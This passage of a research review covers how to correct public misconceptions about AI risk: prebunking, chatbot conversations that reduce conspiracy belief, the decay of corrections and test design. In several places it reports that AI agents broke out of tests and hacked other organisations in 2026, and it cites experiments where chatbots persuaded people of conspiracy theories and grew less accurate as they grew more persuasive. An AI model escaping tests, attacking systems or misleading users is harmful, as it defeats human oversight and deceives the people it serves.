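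In *Investigating the role of source and source trust in prebunks and debunks*, Bruns, Dessart and colleagues (2024) tested fuller messages in a larger experiment. They gave 5,228 people in Germany, Greece, Ireland and Poland a misleading article about climate change or COVID-19 vaccines. Some first read a warning about common misleading techniques, while others read a correction afterwards. Either message roughly halved the odds that someone would strongly agree with the false claim. Corrections did slightly better. They lowered the share of people who agreed by about 2 percentage points more than warnings did, and the share who strongly agreed by about 1 point more. Warnings and corrections were equally effective at making the article seem less credible.

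Several of the researchers worked for the European Commission, which was also the named source of some messages. But they had no obvious reason to favour corrections over warnings, and naming the Commission made little difference overall.

*Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility* (Carey, Fogarty and colleagues, 2025) gives slight evidence for the opposite conclusion. In the United States, the study compared giving people facts about election security before the 2022 midterms with showing them corrections of earlier fraud claims from sources who spoke against their own interests. Both increased trust in elections, but the facts given in advance did better over time, according to Tech Policy Press' *Bolstering Election Credibility in the US and Brazil*. The messages differed in content as well as timing, so timing may not explain the difference in results.

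Another experiment by the same team raises doubts about a central part of McGuire's theory, that the warning itself helps because people who expect an attack prepare for it. Tech Policy Press reports that the facts worked about equally well with or without a warning. The Brazilian magazine Pesquisa FAPESP reports that the facts worked better when the message didn't mention conspiracies. In the Lucy Institute's *‘Prebunking’ false election claims may boost trust in elections*, one of the researchers suggests that warned people can become more sceptical of the message. An inoculation about AI should therefore have a short warning and consist mostly of facts.

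Making people distrust a source also works less well than explaining what is wrong with a claim. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which 1,223 Americans read a misleading article about economics, written largely by ChatGPT. Some first read a warning that AI-written text can be biased or invented. The warning reduced their trust in AI-written text, but the article influenced their reasoning about as much as it did without the warning. The researchers suggest that participants didn't know enough economics to see what was wrong with the article.

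In the second experiment, a correction after the misleading article reduced the article's influence by 0.36 standard deviations. The warning reduced it by 0.25, but that effect could have been chance, as could the difference between the two. Only people who got both the warning and the correction reasoned much like people who had never read the article.

Timing probably matters less than whether the message explains the error, and writers often can't choose the timing. A charity can prepare people for predictable claims, such as "chatbots are only autocomplete", but it can't refute a rumour that hasn't started. Many people have already heard the common misconceptions about AI, so a message meant as an advance warning will reach some of them as a correction. When there is a choice, it also depends on how quickly a warning's protection fades.

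### Two inoculations for AI risk

The following inoculation covers a false choice that people use to dismiss AI risk:

> Some people will try to talk you out of a worry by making you choose between two things when you could have both. Someone might say, "Either you care about people losing their jobs to AI today, or you waste your time on science fiction about AI getting out of control." But you can care about both, just as a town can pay for ambulances and flood defences. When someone offers you only two options, you can ask whether there is a third. Sometimes there isn't, as when a charity can afford only one project. It's then fair to argue that people who have lost their jobs should come first.

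The next one covers fake experts, a technique that can make AI seem more frightening than the evidence justifies:

> Frightening claims about AI sometimes come from "experts" who are in no position to know. For example, a post might read, "A leading scientist has calculated that AI will kill us all by 2031." It's worth asking who the scientist is, what they have studied and how anyone could calculate such a date. If the post doesn't include the answers, it gives you no reason to believe the date. Some frightening claims do deserve attention. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their own AI agents had broken out of tests and hacked other organisations. The companies were in a position to know and had little reason to invent it.

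Each text gives a short warning, a weak example of a misleading argument or claim, and a refutation. It ends with a sound argument or true claim that resembles the misleading one, so that readers don't reject both. This last step is an untested precaution, and it may weaken the inoculation because readers have to remember a distinction as well as a warning.

### When the inoculation targets a sound argument

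Inoculation can protect a false belief as easily as a true one. Suppose the podcast host had told the bus driver: "People will say that a machine doesn't have to be conscious to be dangerous. That's just how they scare you." When the driver later read the correction, he might have taken it for the trick he had been warned about.

Both sides of the AI debate could warn people in advance. A company could tell its customers to expect scare stories from people who want attention, and a campaign group could tell its supporters to expect reassurance from people the industry pays. Each warning would be true of some people, but it would also give those who heard it an excuse to ignore the other side's next argument, however good it was. This danger is greater with AI than with vaccines because more of the argument is about forecasts, and anyone who warns the public against a wrong forecast has to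 decide first which forecast is wrong.

Researchers who favour inoculating people against misleading techniques can reasonably reply that a warning about false choices doesn't tell people what to think about AI, and that it applies to both "ban AI or die" and "build AI or fall behind". This reply assumes that the techniques are a reliable sign of a bad argument, which Stafford notes some people doubt. The table compares misleading arguments about AI with sound ones that look similar.

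| Technique | Misleading argument | Sound argument that looks similar |
|---|---|---|
| False choice | "Ban AI now or everyone dies" | "The company can finish its safety tests or release the model tomorrow, but it can't do both" |
| Fake expert | "A top scientist says AI can never be dangerous" | A leading researcher explains why he thinks the danger is small |
| Emotional manipulation | "AI is coming for your children" | An accurate and frightening report of the 2026 break-outs |
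| Conspiratorial reasoning | "The labs are all hiding a conscious AI" | "The company hasn't published its test results, and we should ask why" |

People can't sort these arguments by style alone. They need to know whether the company really faces a deadline or whether the researcher knows the subject.

The results from Lu and colleagues suggest that inoculation does not usually make people reject true information. Inoculation against techniques left belief in true information almost unchanged on average, with an effect of 0.04. Inoculation against specific claims raised it by 0.40, perhaps because those messages also taught people relevant facts. But such experiments use items already known to be true, and nobody seems to have tested whether inoculated people reject sound arguments about a disputed forecast.

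People can also be unfair in choosing which techniques to warn about. A company could warn only about emotional language, which its critics use more, and a campaign group could warn only about experts with a financial interest. Each would teach a real skill, but in a way that helped its own side. It would be fairer to use misleading examples from both sides and have critics from each side check them before publication.

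Inoculating people against a specific claim is safest when the evidence has settled the question, as with the false belief that ChatGPT looks up every answer in a database. A writer who expects people to soon hear a bad argument about a disputed forecast can answer it openly, but should present the strongest version of the argument rather than a weakened one.

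## Corrections made in conversation with a chatbot

A chatbot can ask people why they believe a false claim and respond to their reasons, whereas someone writing a correction has to guess those reasons. In experiments, conversations of under ten minutes lowered people's belief in conspiracy theories by about a fifth, and the effect lasted at least two months. But chatbots were about as good at talking people into conspiracy theories when researchers told them to. The evidence covers conspiracy theories, economics and political opinions, and nobody appears to have tested such conversations on beliefs about AI risk.

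### Three rounds with a chatbot

The best-known experiments are in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and gave their reasons. The AI model GPT-4 Turbo summarized each theory in a short statement, which the person rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers excluded anyone whose rating was below 50.

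The model then received the person's reasons and rating, with an instruction to talk the person out of the theory. The person and the model exchanged three rounds of messages, which took 8.4 minutes on average, and then the person rated the statement again. A control group chatted with the model about something unrelated, and everyone in both groups knew they were talking to an AI.

Nieman Lab's *An AI chatbot helped Americans who believe in conspiracy theories* (2024) prints a conversation with someone who thought aliens had visited a Miami shopping mall. The chatbot explained why many police might respond to a fight between teenagers. The participant then asked why the mall was so brightly lit, and why police had surrounded a figure in a photo without arresting anyone. The chatbot answered both questions, and the participant's rating fell from 78 to 12.

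Most people changed their minds much less than that. In the first experiment, belief fell by 21.43% among people who discussed their theory and by 1.04% in the control group. In the second, it fell by 19.41% and 2.94% respectively. Only 27.4% of those who discussed their theory in the first experiment ended up below 50 on the belief scale, so most still leaned towards believing it.

The effect sizes were 1.15 and 0.79, far above the average of 0.16 that Stasielowicz found for attempts to correct conspiracy theories. Some of that gap comes from how *d* works. The first experiment lowered belief by 16.8 points more than the control chat, which implies a standard deviation of about 15:

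16.8 / 1.15 = 14.6

Answers were probably close together because everyone had started at 50 or above. If the standard deviation were 25, the same drops would give effect sizes of 0.67 and 0.49, which are still large for correcting a conspiracy theory.

The researchers contacted people from the first experiment again after ten days and after two months, and found no significant change in their beliefs since the end of the conversation. About 14% didn't complete the follow-up. Even if all of them had gone back to their original belief, the difference from the control group would still have been 12.7 points.

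In June 2026 *Science* published Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* about the paper behind these figures. Phelan wrote that the researchers had applied their rules for excluding people inconsistently, and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. Costello and colleagues posted corrected data in September, with 2,044 people in the main analyses instead of 2,190. The corrected results still show a fall of about 20% that persisted after two months, but the exact percentages above come from the original version.

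Other experiments make the result more believable. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that Brendan Nyhan, whose early work made the backfire effect famous, says he and his students have reproduced the result twice. *Short dialogues with AI reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories* reports a similar success with 1,224 Americans, using a different company's model. The conversations also improved attitudes towards Jews among people who had started with an unfavourable view of them.

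### What does the work

The evidence in the chatbot's replies seems to matter most. *Just the facts* tested eight versions of the conversation on 1,297 people. The chatbot still reduced belief in the theory when its replies were concise, when people were told to debate it, and when they knew it was trying to change their minds. The effect disappeared only when the chatbot had to persuade people without giving evidence against the theory.

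Corrections from a chatbot seem to work whether people think they are talking to an AI or a human expert. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, 955 people discussed a conspiracy theory or another unfounded belief with an AI model. The researchers told some of them that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to a human expert. Belief fell in both groups, with no significant difference between them. A human expert with the same knowledge and patience might therefore do as well, but few experts can answer thousands of people one at a time.

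Conversation also works better than simpler corrections. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of election fraud. Conversations about each person's own claim lowered belief more than a bare statement that the claim was wrong. A fact sheet is a harder comparison because it also contains evidence. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* reports that, after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, a five-round conversation worked better than a fact sheet or an unrelated chat, with an effect size of 0.38.

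In the largest study of persuasion by chatbots, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 models argue for positions on 707 political issues with 76,977 people in the UK. A 200-word message written by GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points out of 100, and a conversation with the same model moved it by 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5, the message moved opinion by 6.9 points and the conversation by 3.6 points more. In both cases, the message had about two-thirds of the conversation's effect. So a charity that can only publish a web page still gets most of the benefit, at least among people who would read the page.

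Tailoring arguments to the person helped surprisingly little. Hackenburg and colleagues told some models the person's age, politics and reasons for their view, among other things, and this added only 0.4 points. Chatbots may still work by answering people's own reasons, since people can raise those reasons in any conversation and a model may not need them in advance.

Talking to a chatbot could help correct the bus driver's misconception. He might say that a machine without feelings has no reason to hurt anyone, and the chatbot could reply with the example of the heat-seeking missile. If he then said that engineers would switch a dangerous AI off anyway, the chatbot could respond to that too, whereas a written correction about consciousness would not address it.

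### More persuasive and less accurate

Hackenburg and colleagues found that models were most persuasive when they filled a conversation with checkable claims. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But the changes that made models more persuasive often made their claims less accurate.

| Change | Persuasion, points out of 100 | Share of claims that were accurate |
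|---|---|---|
| Using a newer version of GPT-4o | +3.5 | Down 12.5 percentage points |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | +2.3 | Down from 78% to 62% for the newer GPT-4o |
| Picking the most persuasive of 12 or more replies, with open models | +2.3 | Down 2.2 percentage points |

In the second row, a model told to use facts oddly got more of them wrong, possibly because it ran out of good evidence and kept making claims. The errors don't seem to have been what persuaded people, since telling a model to make things up produced more false claims without making it significantly more persuasive.

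These conversations were about political opinions, and their effect faded more than the effect on conspiracy theories did. Between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after a month. The two studies differ in too many ways to say why, but people who drop a false belief may hear fewer arguments for returning to it than people who change their minds about a political issue.

### Chatbots that argue for the false claim

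In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) report four experiments with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. The researchers told an AI model to argue against the theory with some people and for it with others. The first three experiments used GPT-4o.

| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief when it argued against | Change in belief when it argued for |
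|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | −12.1 | +13.6 |
| Standard | −12.9 | +11.9 |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | −11.0 | +4.6 |

Instructing the model to be accurate weakened its corrections little, if at all, but removed most of its ability to mislead. Some of the remaining 4.6-point effect came from true statements selected and arranged to suggest something false. In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 all raised belief when told to. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued the other side, and belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince.

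A corrective conversation undid the harm in the first experiment. The researchers told people that the chatbot had misled them and had another copy of the model rebut the false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. But the correction came straight away and the researchers admitted the deception, whereas someone misled at home may never find out.

People can't be relied on to notice when a chatbot is misleading them. Participants in one study thought the chatbot that argued for a conspiracy theory gave stronger arguments and was more collaborative than the one that argued against it. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a Penn State study in which people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when it was badly wrong.

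### Telling people that the chatbot is biased

A chatbot's accurate correction can be less persuasive when people think the chatbot is politically biased against their side. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. They told ChatGPT to stay truthful. Before the conversation, some participants read that its training data favoured sources on the other side of politics, next to a photo of OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, with a politician from the opposing party.

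Agreement with the false belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without the warning, and by 0.86 points with it:

(1.20 − 0.86) / 1.20 = 28%

The warning therefore removed more than a quarter of the effect. The share of people who completely reversed their view fell from 34.4% to 22.1%. A milder warning without the photo weakened the correction by 23%. People who saw the stronger warning wrote and argued back more, so they don't seem to have simply stopped paying attention.

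A warning that doesn't mention politics can work too. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some of their 3,208 participants that people can instruct chatbots to persuade and that chatbots may give one-sided information. The warning cut the change in these participants' political attitudes by 48% without significantly reducing their general trust in AI.

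This warning had a much larger effect than the one in *Just the facts*, which told people that the AI was trying to change their minds. Hearing that someone may leave things out may matter more than knowing that they want to persuade you. The subjects also differed. Housing policy has decent arguments on both sides, so a warned person can easily think of what the chatbot left out. That is harder for someone defending the belief that aliens were at a mall. Orchinik and Rand acknowledge that warnings may work differently on factual beliefs, but the result on economics suggests that they can still make corrections less effective.

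### When the subject is AI

In these experiments, the chatbot's maker had no obvious stake in the answer. But if the driver asks ChatGPT whether AI is dangerous, he is asking a product about itself. Its maker earns more if people feel comfortable using it, and also decides how to train the model to answer.

If the chatbot tells him that an AI needn't be conscious to do harm, his distrust may make him more likely to believe it, because the answer seems to go against the company's interest. It may also make him less likely to believe it, if he suspects that the company likes its products to sound powerful. The woman who has lost sleep over a supposed proof of extinction has a simpler reason for doubt. The chatbot is right to tell her that no such proof exists, but that is also what she would expect an AI company to want her to hear.

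People who fear AI may also trust chatbots less. In the 2024 experiments by Costello and colleagues, people who trusted AI less changed their minds less, though belief still typically fell by about 10 points among those with minimal trust. If so, alarming misconceptions could be harder for a chatbot to correct than reassuring ones. We would expect the reverse if people mainly believe what they want to.

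Suspicion would sometimes be justified. A chatbot could reassure people without saying anything false, for example by telling them that no AI has permanently escaped human control and leaving out the break-outs of 2026. A model that finished training before the summer of 2026 and can't search the web might leave them out because it has no record of them. A chatbot told to be persuasive could easily correct the driver's error about consciousness and then talk him into accepting a forecast.

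The study closest to a test on AI is *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), in which 1,035 people talked to a chatbot that might be manipulating them. One of the statements in the study was "AI can provide emotional support". This is an opinion about what AI is good for, and the researchers measured beliefs only immediately after the conversation.

### What a fair test would compare

A fair test would need more than one comparison group, because talking to a chatbot can change what people think about chatbots whatever the subject. Someone who thinks they are "only autocomplete" might change his mind after getting good advice about his tomatoes. Researchers could assign people at random to one of four groups:

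| Group | What it would help to show |
|---|---|
| Discusses the false belief with a chatbot that names the AI company behind it | How well the company's own product does |
| Has the same conversation with the same model, but the screen names only the university running it | Whether the company's name matters |
| Reads a written correction with the same main facts, for about as long | Whether conversation adds anything |
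| Talks to the same model about gardening | How much comes from using a chatbot at all |

The test should include one reassuring misconception and one alarming one. If naming the company weakened only the correction of the alarming misconception, people would probably be discounting claims that suit the company. If it weakened both corrections, the more likely reason would be that people distrust the company in general. The researchers should also have people who disagree about AI risk check a sample of the conversations for false claims, missing facts and forecasts presented as settled.

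## How long the change lasts

The effect of a correction usually starts to fade within days, and little may remain after a month or two. The effects of some messages last longer, and short reminders seem to help. Most of the follow-up studies covered politics, COVID-19 and climate change. One 2016 experiment followed people who had read about AI risk, but it tested persuasive essays instead of corrections.

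### Fact-checks weeks later

Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood tested 22 fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. They report in *The global effectiveness of fact-checking* (2021) that the fact-checks lowered false beliefs by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale. Most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later, though they may have been much smaller by then. Three fact-checking organisations helped to set up the study and would have liked a good result. One of them, Full Fact, says in *Fact checking works* (2021) that all three had decided to publish the findings whatever they were.

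Dartmouth's *Fact Checks on COVID-19 Misperceptions Need Boosters* (2022) describes a less encouraging study by John Carey, Brendan Nyhan and others. Some participants in the United States and Great Britain read articles correcting four false claims about COVID-19, such as the claim that antibiotics cure it, while others read unrelated articles. The corrections lowered belief in the false claims by 0.227 points in the United States and 0.248 in Britain, on a scale from 1 to 4. When the researchers surveyed the same people again, about five weeks later in the United States and eight weeks later in Britain, they could no longer find a clear effect.

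A small effect may have survived. The results rule out a remaining drop of more than 0.055 points in the United States and 0.087 in Britain:

0.055 / 0.227 = 24%

0.087 / 0.248 = 35%

At most about a quarter of the original effect remained in the United States, and about a third in Britain. Some people read the same corrections again in the later survey, which lowered their belief about as much as it did for first-time readers. Repeating a correction therefore seems to restore its effect without increasing it.

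The effect of correcting American political claims faded even faster. *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (2026) reports two experiments with 6,983 people in which fact-checks lost most of their effect within two weeks. According to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Extend the power of a fact-check with accuracy prompts*, the effect weakened after about five to seven days.

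These results conflict less than they seem to. The four-country fact-checks lowered belief by about 15% of the scale's length, compared with about 8% for the COVID-19 articles, so their effect could have halved and still been easy to detect. It also had less time to fade than the effect of the COVID-19 corrections.

### Why corrections fade

People may forget a correction, or they may keep hearing the false claim. They may also lose the motivation to resist it.

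The best evidence for forgetting comes from Swire-Thompson, Dobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Memory failure predicts belief regression after the correction of misinformation*. They asked 612 Americans to rate 16 false claims and 16 true ones from 0 to 10. About two-thirds then read short explanations of which claims were false and which were true. Everyone rated the claims again straight away and a month later, and those who had read the explanations also said whether they remembered each claim as true or false.

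The researchers measured how far each person's belief had slid back. Suppose the bus driver's belief that only a conscious machine can be dangerous was 7 before the correction, 2 just after it and 4 a month later:

(4 − 2) / (7 − 2) = 0.4

In the experiment, memory explained 66% of the variation in how far people returned to their earlier beliefs. Over the month, the rate of forgetting quadrupled, while the share who remembered that a claim was false but believed it anyway stayed about the same. By the end of the month, 57% of those who believed the false claims thought the researchers had told them the claims were true.

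Some of that forgetting could result from the belief returning. Someone who again thinks that mercury in vaccines is harmful may assume that this is what he read. But if people mostly remembered the corrections and had stopped accepting them, the share who believed a claim they remembered as false should have grown.

It is less clear how much damage comes from hearing the false claim again. Carey and Nyhan's team suggest that the flood of news and misinformation about COVID-19 may have overwhelmed their fact-checks. In the four-country study, however, seeing misinformation raised false beliefs by less than 0.07 points. If the effects of repeated exposure added up, it would take more than eight exposures to cancel a 0.59-point correction. For the driver, a weekly podcast that repeated the claim about consciousness could do this in about two months.

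### Reminders of the content and reminders of the threat

Inoculation theory gives motivation a larger role, because people who expect an attack on their beliefs should prepare for it. Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) compared motivation with memory in five experiments with 11,759 Americans, reported in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*. They tested a text about the scientific consensus on climate change, the game *Bad News* and a video about emotional language. Some participants also received a reminder, or "booster", eight or nine days later.

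The table gives effect sizes relative to people who had no inoculation. Each row uses a different measure, so it's safer to compare figures within a row than between rows.

| Inoculation | Straight afterwards | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days, no reminder | After 29 days, with a reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Game | 0.78 | 0.24, possibly chance | No clear effect | No clear effect |
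| Video | 0.30 | Not measured | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

The text and the video still had some effect after a month, but the game's effect was already doubtful after nine days. The text covered one claim, which may be easier to remember than the game's six techniques.

In the video experiment, a reminder video that explained again how to spot emotional manipulation gave an effect of 0.44 after 29 days. A reminder video that only warned people about the threat of misinformation gave 0.26, hardly more than the 0.23 for people who had no reminder. The threat video didn't make people feel more motivated, so the experiment doesn't show what a reminder that did motivate them would do.

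Maertens and colleagues conclude that memory matters most, but some of their results don't fully support this. Showing people the original video again improved their memory at least as much as the memory video did, yet gave an effect of only 0.25. A short version of the game also improved people's memory of what they had learned but didn't clearly make them better at resisting misinformation. Remembering a lesson may not be enough if people don't notice when to use it.

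These figures may also overstate how long the effect lasts for ordinary readers. People in the video experiment took a test straight after watching. *Misinformation interventions decay rapidly without an immediate posttest* (Capewell, Maertens and colleagues, 2024) found that inoculation fades quickly without such a test. In the text and game experiments, almost half of the participants had dropped out by the one-month survey.

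Testing people straight after a correction may therefore be an easy way to make it last. But making people work with the material doesn't always slow the fading. Spearing and colleagues found that graphs with questions made fact-checks work better from the start, but did not reduce how far people's beliefs slid back.

### A test with essays on AI risk

In *AI Persuasion Experiment* (September 2016), the blogger Scott Alexander asked his readers to read an essay on AI risk and answer some questions. He invited everyone to take part, especially people who knew nothing about the subject or thought it was stupid.

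Alexander assigned each reader one of five essays by the last digit of their birth date. Four argued that AI could be dangerous: a long article from the website Wait But Why, a draft by Alexander, and pieces by Lyle Cantor and Michael Cohen. The control group read an essay by the physicist Sean Carroll about whether we live in a simulation. Alexander removed the authors' names, and only about 10% of readers were fairly sure who had written their essay. Seventy per cent said they had finished it.

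The main question in Alexander's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* was "Overall, how concerned are you about AI risk?", answered on a scale from 1 to 10. Concern rose by an average of 0.5 points. People who had read one of the four essays were significantly more concerned than the control group, but no essay was clearly better than the others. Answers to narrower questions also changed. For example, the rating for how likely a superintelligent AI was to turn hostile rose from 6.4 to 6.8.

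A month later, Alexander invited the same people to answer again. About two-thirds of the effect remained, and all four essay groups were still significantly more concerned than the control group. Concern had fallen most among people who had read Cantor's essay, but Alexander attributed this to chance.

The experiment's participants were readers of one blog, and only about 2% of them had never heard of the debate about AI risk, so the results give little idea of how the general public would have reacted. Participants who knew only a little about the debate became 0.8 points more concerned, which wasn't clearly different from the average change.

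Participants may also have given the answers they thought Alexander wanted. One commenter pointed out that people could tell whether their essay was meant to persuade them, and wondered whether a less popular blogger would get the same result. Alexander tried to limit this problem by asking only about half of the participants to rate their concern beforehand, so the rest had no earlier rating to raise. Both groups gave similar results, but someone who wanted to please him could have picked a high number either way.

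Part of the 0.5-point rise was probably not due to the essays' arguments. According to a commenter who analysed the data, 62% to 64% of people became more convinced after reading one of the four essays, but so did 50% of the control group, who read about simulations. Answering questions about AI, or expecting to be persuaded, may have been enough to change their views.

Many people also dropped out. Of 3,627 people in the first round, 2,347 returned, or 65%. If the essays had affected everyone equally at first, and everyone who left had gone back to their original view, the share of the effect remaining would be:

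0.67 × 0.65 = 43%

A commenter on *AI Persuasion Followup Survey* (2016) noticed that the follow-up form had no option for people whose birth dates ended in 8, who were half of the control group. Alexander fixed the form after the comment, so he probably lost few answers.

The experiment had these problems, but it also had a control group, thousands of participants and a follow-up. Few later tests of messages about AI risk have had all three. However, it measured concern, and the effect of correcting a factual error might fade faster or slower.

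### What might be left after six months

If an effect keeps losing a third of its remaining strength every month, its half-life, the time it takes to halve, is:

ln(0.5) / ln(2/3) ≈ 1.7 months

After six months, the share remaining would be:

(2/3)⁶ = 0.088

Less than 10% would be left. The 0.5-point rise in concern would have shrunk to 0.04 points, which hardly any survey could detect.

A small difference in the one-month figure changes these estimates a lot. In the comments, Alexander wrote that the original 0.5-point change had shrunk by about 0.2 points, which leaves 60% instead of 67%. The half-life would then be 1.4 months, and about 5% of the change would remain at six months.

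The rate of decay may not be constant either. Suppose that half of the effect were permanent and the other half lost two-thirds of its strength each month. Two-thirds of the total would remain after one month, as in Alexander's experiment, but 50% would remain after six months, instead of the 9% that a constant rate would leave. A single follow-up isn't enough to distinguish these patterns.

The text inoculation's effect seems to fade more slowly over time. After eight days, 52% of it was left. At a constant rate, only 9% would have been left after 29 days, but 38% was. The 38% figure is imprecise, but people often forget in this way, quickly at first and then more slowly.

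The effects of different messages also fade at different rates. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 40% of the change in political opinions remained after a month, which implies a half-life of about three weeks. The effects of the chatbot conversations about conspiracy theories showed no significant fading after two months.

### A schedule of reminders

If a correction's effect halves every 1.7 months, a charity that wanted to keep at least half of it would have to renew the correction about seven times a year. If the correction initially lowered belief by 10 points out of 100 and each reminder fully restored the effect, the reduction would fall from 10 points to 5 between reminders and average about 7.

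If the change fades fastest at the start, the first reminders should come sooner and the later ones can be further apart. The following schedule is for readers of the correction about consciousness.

| When | What to send | Why then |
|---|---|---|
| At the end of the article | A question: "Does an AI have to be conscious to be dangerous?", followed by the answer | A test straight away seems to slow the fading |
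| After a week | Two sentences on how a heat-seeking missile follows a target without feelings | Some fact-checks weaken after five to seven days |
| After a month | The same question, with the answer and a new example | Many people will have forgotten the correction by now |
| Every three months after that | A short version, checked against the latest evidence | Fading may have slowed, but the facts may have changed |

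Nobody has tested this schedule, and the three-month gap is a guess. A charity could try it on half of its subscribers and see whether they remember more than the others.

The reminders should refresh the explanation, because warnings that "misinformation about AI is everywhere" are unlikely to help. A reminder can be very short. In the 2026 experiments on political claims, asking people to think again about whether a claim was accurate helped the correction last for up to two weeks, without repeating the whole fact-check. But someone who has forgotten the answer could get it wrong the second time, so including the answer seems safer.

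Frequent reminders could lead people to think that a false claim is widely believed. Wack, Allan and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing How Fact‐Checks Influence Accuracy and Consensus Judgments*, describe this concern that repeated fact-checks may create an "illusory consensus". A charity can reduce this risk by leading with the explanation and mentioning the myth only briefly.

### When the news changes

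An accurate reminder may become false within two months. The COVID-19 researchers had this problem with their survey. The claim that a proven vaccine existed was false in the early rounds and true in the later ones. They first listed as false the claim that the Chinese government was covering up a laboratory leak of the virus, but it later became an open question.

A reminder that no AI had ever escaped its developers' control would have gone out of date in the same way in summer 2026. The correction about consciousness is less likely to go out of date because it doesn't depend on what has happened so far.

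News can also serve as a reminder. The break-outs were a real example of AI agents doing damage, whether or not the agents were conscious, and a charity could have used them to repeat its explanation while readers were interested. The same news could also revive the alarming belief that AI has already escaped for good, so it is better to time reminders to big events than to fixed dates.

Events also make it harder to measure how much a correction's effect fades. Suppose people who read a correction rate their belief in a false claim at 40 out of 100, while people who didn't read it rate theirs at 50. Then a well-reported incident shows that the claim is false, and the ratings fall to 38 and 42. The gap has shrunk from 10 points to 4, which looks as if the correction has lost 60% of its effect. But the people who read it believe the claim less than before, and the gap shrank because the other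 group's belief fell further.

Effective reminders also make mistakes harder to correct. If a charity spends six months reminding 100,000 subscribers that no AI has permanently escaped human control, and then one does, many of them will still remember the old message. The charity would need to send the update to the same people, probably more than once.

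## Testing whether a correction worked

A sound test of a correction about AI risk would need a control group, a follow-up and probably several thousand participants. Two small studies have measured whether a text or a talk about AI risk changed people's views, and both found that people were more concerned afterwards. Neither had a control group, so they can't show how much of the change the message caused.

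### The steps of a sound test

A test of a single correction takes seven steps:

1. Write down one false belief and the true statement that should replace it.
2. Write separate questions about belief, concern and policy support.
3. Add questions about other claims, some true and some false.
4. Publish the plan, including what would count as failure.
5. Let a computer decide at random who reads the correction and who reads an unrelated text of the same length.
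6. Ask both groups the same questions straight afterwards.
7. Ask them again a month later.

Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, even in ways nobody measured. Swire-Thompson and colleagues ran two experiments on backfire. In the first, they collected answers from the corrected group and the comparison group at different times, so a news story could have affected only one group. In the second, they assigned people to the groups at random.

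A test of a correction needs a control group, even if it measures everyone's beliefs before and after. In both of those experiments, people who read no correction believed the false claims slightly more three weeks later, by 0.22 and 0.25 standard deviations, probably because rating the claims once had made them familiar. Without a control group, the researchers would have underestimated how well the corrections worked.

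Belief, concern and policy support also need separate scores, because a single score that combined all three could hide a successful correction.

Testing people on other claims, both true and false, as well as the corrected one shows whether they have become more accurate or only more distrustful. *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work* (Guay, Berinsky and colleagues, 2023) recommends judging an intervention mainly by discernment, which is how well people tell true claims from false ones, and then checking true and false claims separately to see which moved. The separate check matters because interventions can also affect how people judge accurate or harmless material. *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* reports that warning videos sometimes made people worse at judging harmless content.

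A test on AI should also include a false claim that is alarming. If a correction of the bus driver's belief about consciousness worked only by frightening people, they would agree more with the true claim that a machine without feelings can do harm, but also with the false claim that AI has already permanently escaped human control.

Publishing the plan stops researchers from looking through the answers and picking whichever question or group makes the correction look best.

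### Asking people whether they changed their minds

Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach* describes a 2025 pilot study with 100 Americans. Each read one of four short texts about AI risk. One described experts' worries, and another explained how an AI can take its goals too literally. The third compared people training a superintelligent AI to an eight-year-old hiring someone to run a company, and the fourth told a story in which people gradually lose control. Participants spent about three minutes on the whole survey. Of these participants, 79% said the text made them more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 81% said it made them more supportive of federal regulation.

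Wilson's study was a useful pilot. Recruiting 80 of the participants cost only $125.71, and Wilson published the texts, questions and data so others can build on them. Wilson also assigned people to the texts at random, which allows a fair comparison. The story scored highest, but the differences between the texts could easily have been due to chance.

The pilot can't show that any of the texts raised concern, because every participant read one. The answer options also included three grades of "more concerned" but only one "less concerned", so someone who ticked a box at random would have chosen "more" 60% of the time. The other 20 participants were friends and family, who had been hearing about AI risk from Wilson for months.

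Wilson also reports an effect size of 0.228 (Cohen's *f*) and calls it a moderate impact on concern. But Cohen's *f* measures how much the results for the four texts differed from each other. It could be the same whether all four texts raised concern a lot or none raised it at all.

The biggest problem is that the question asked people whether the reading had changed their concern. Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, show that people often answer such questions by giving their current opinion, not how it changed. In a 2017 poll in Alabama, 29% of voters said that allegations of sexual misconduct made them more likely to support the Senate candidate Roy Moore. Most of them probably meant that they supported him anyway.

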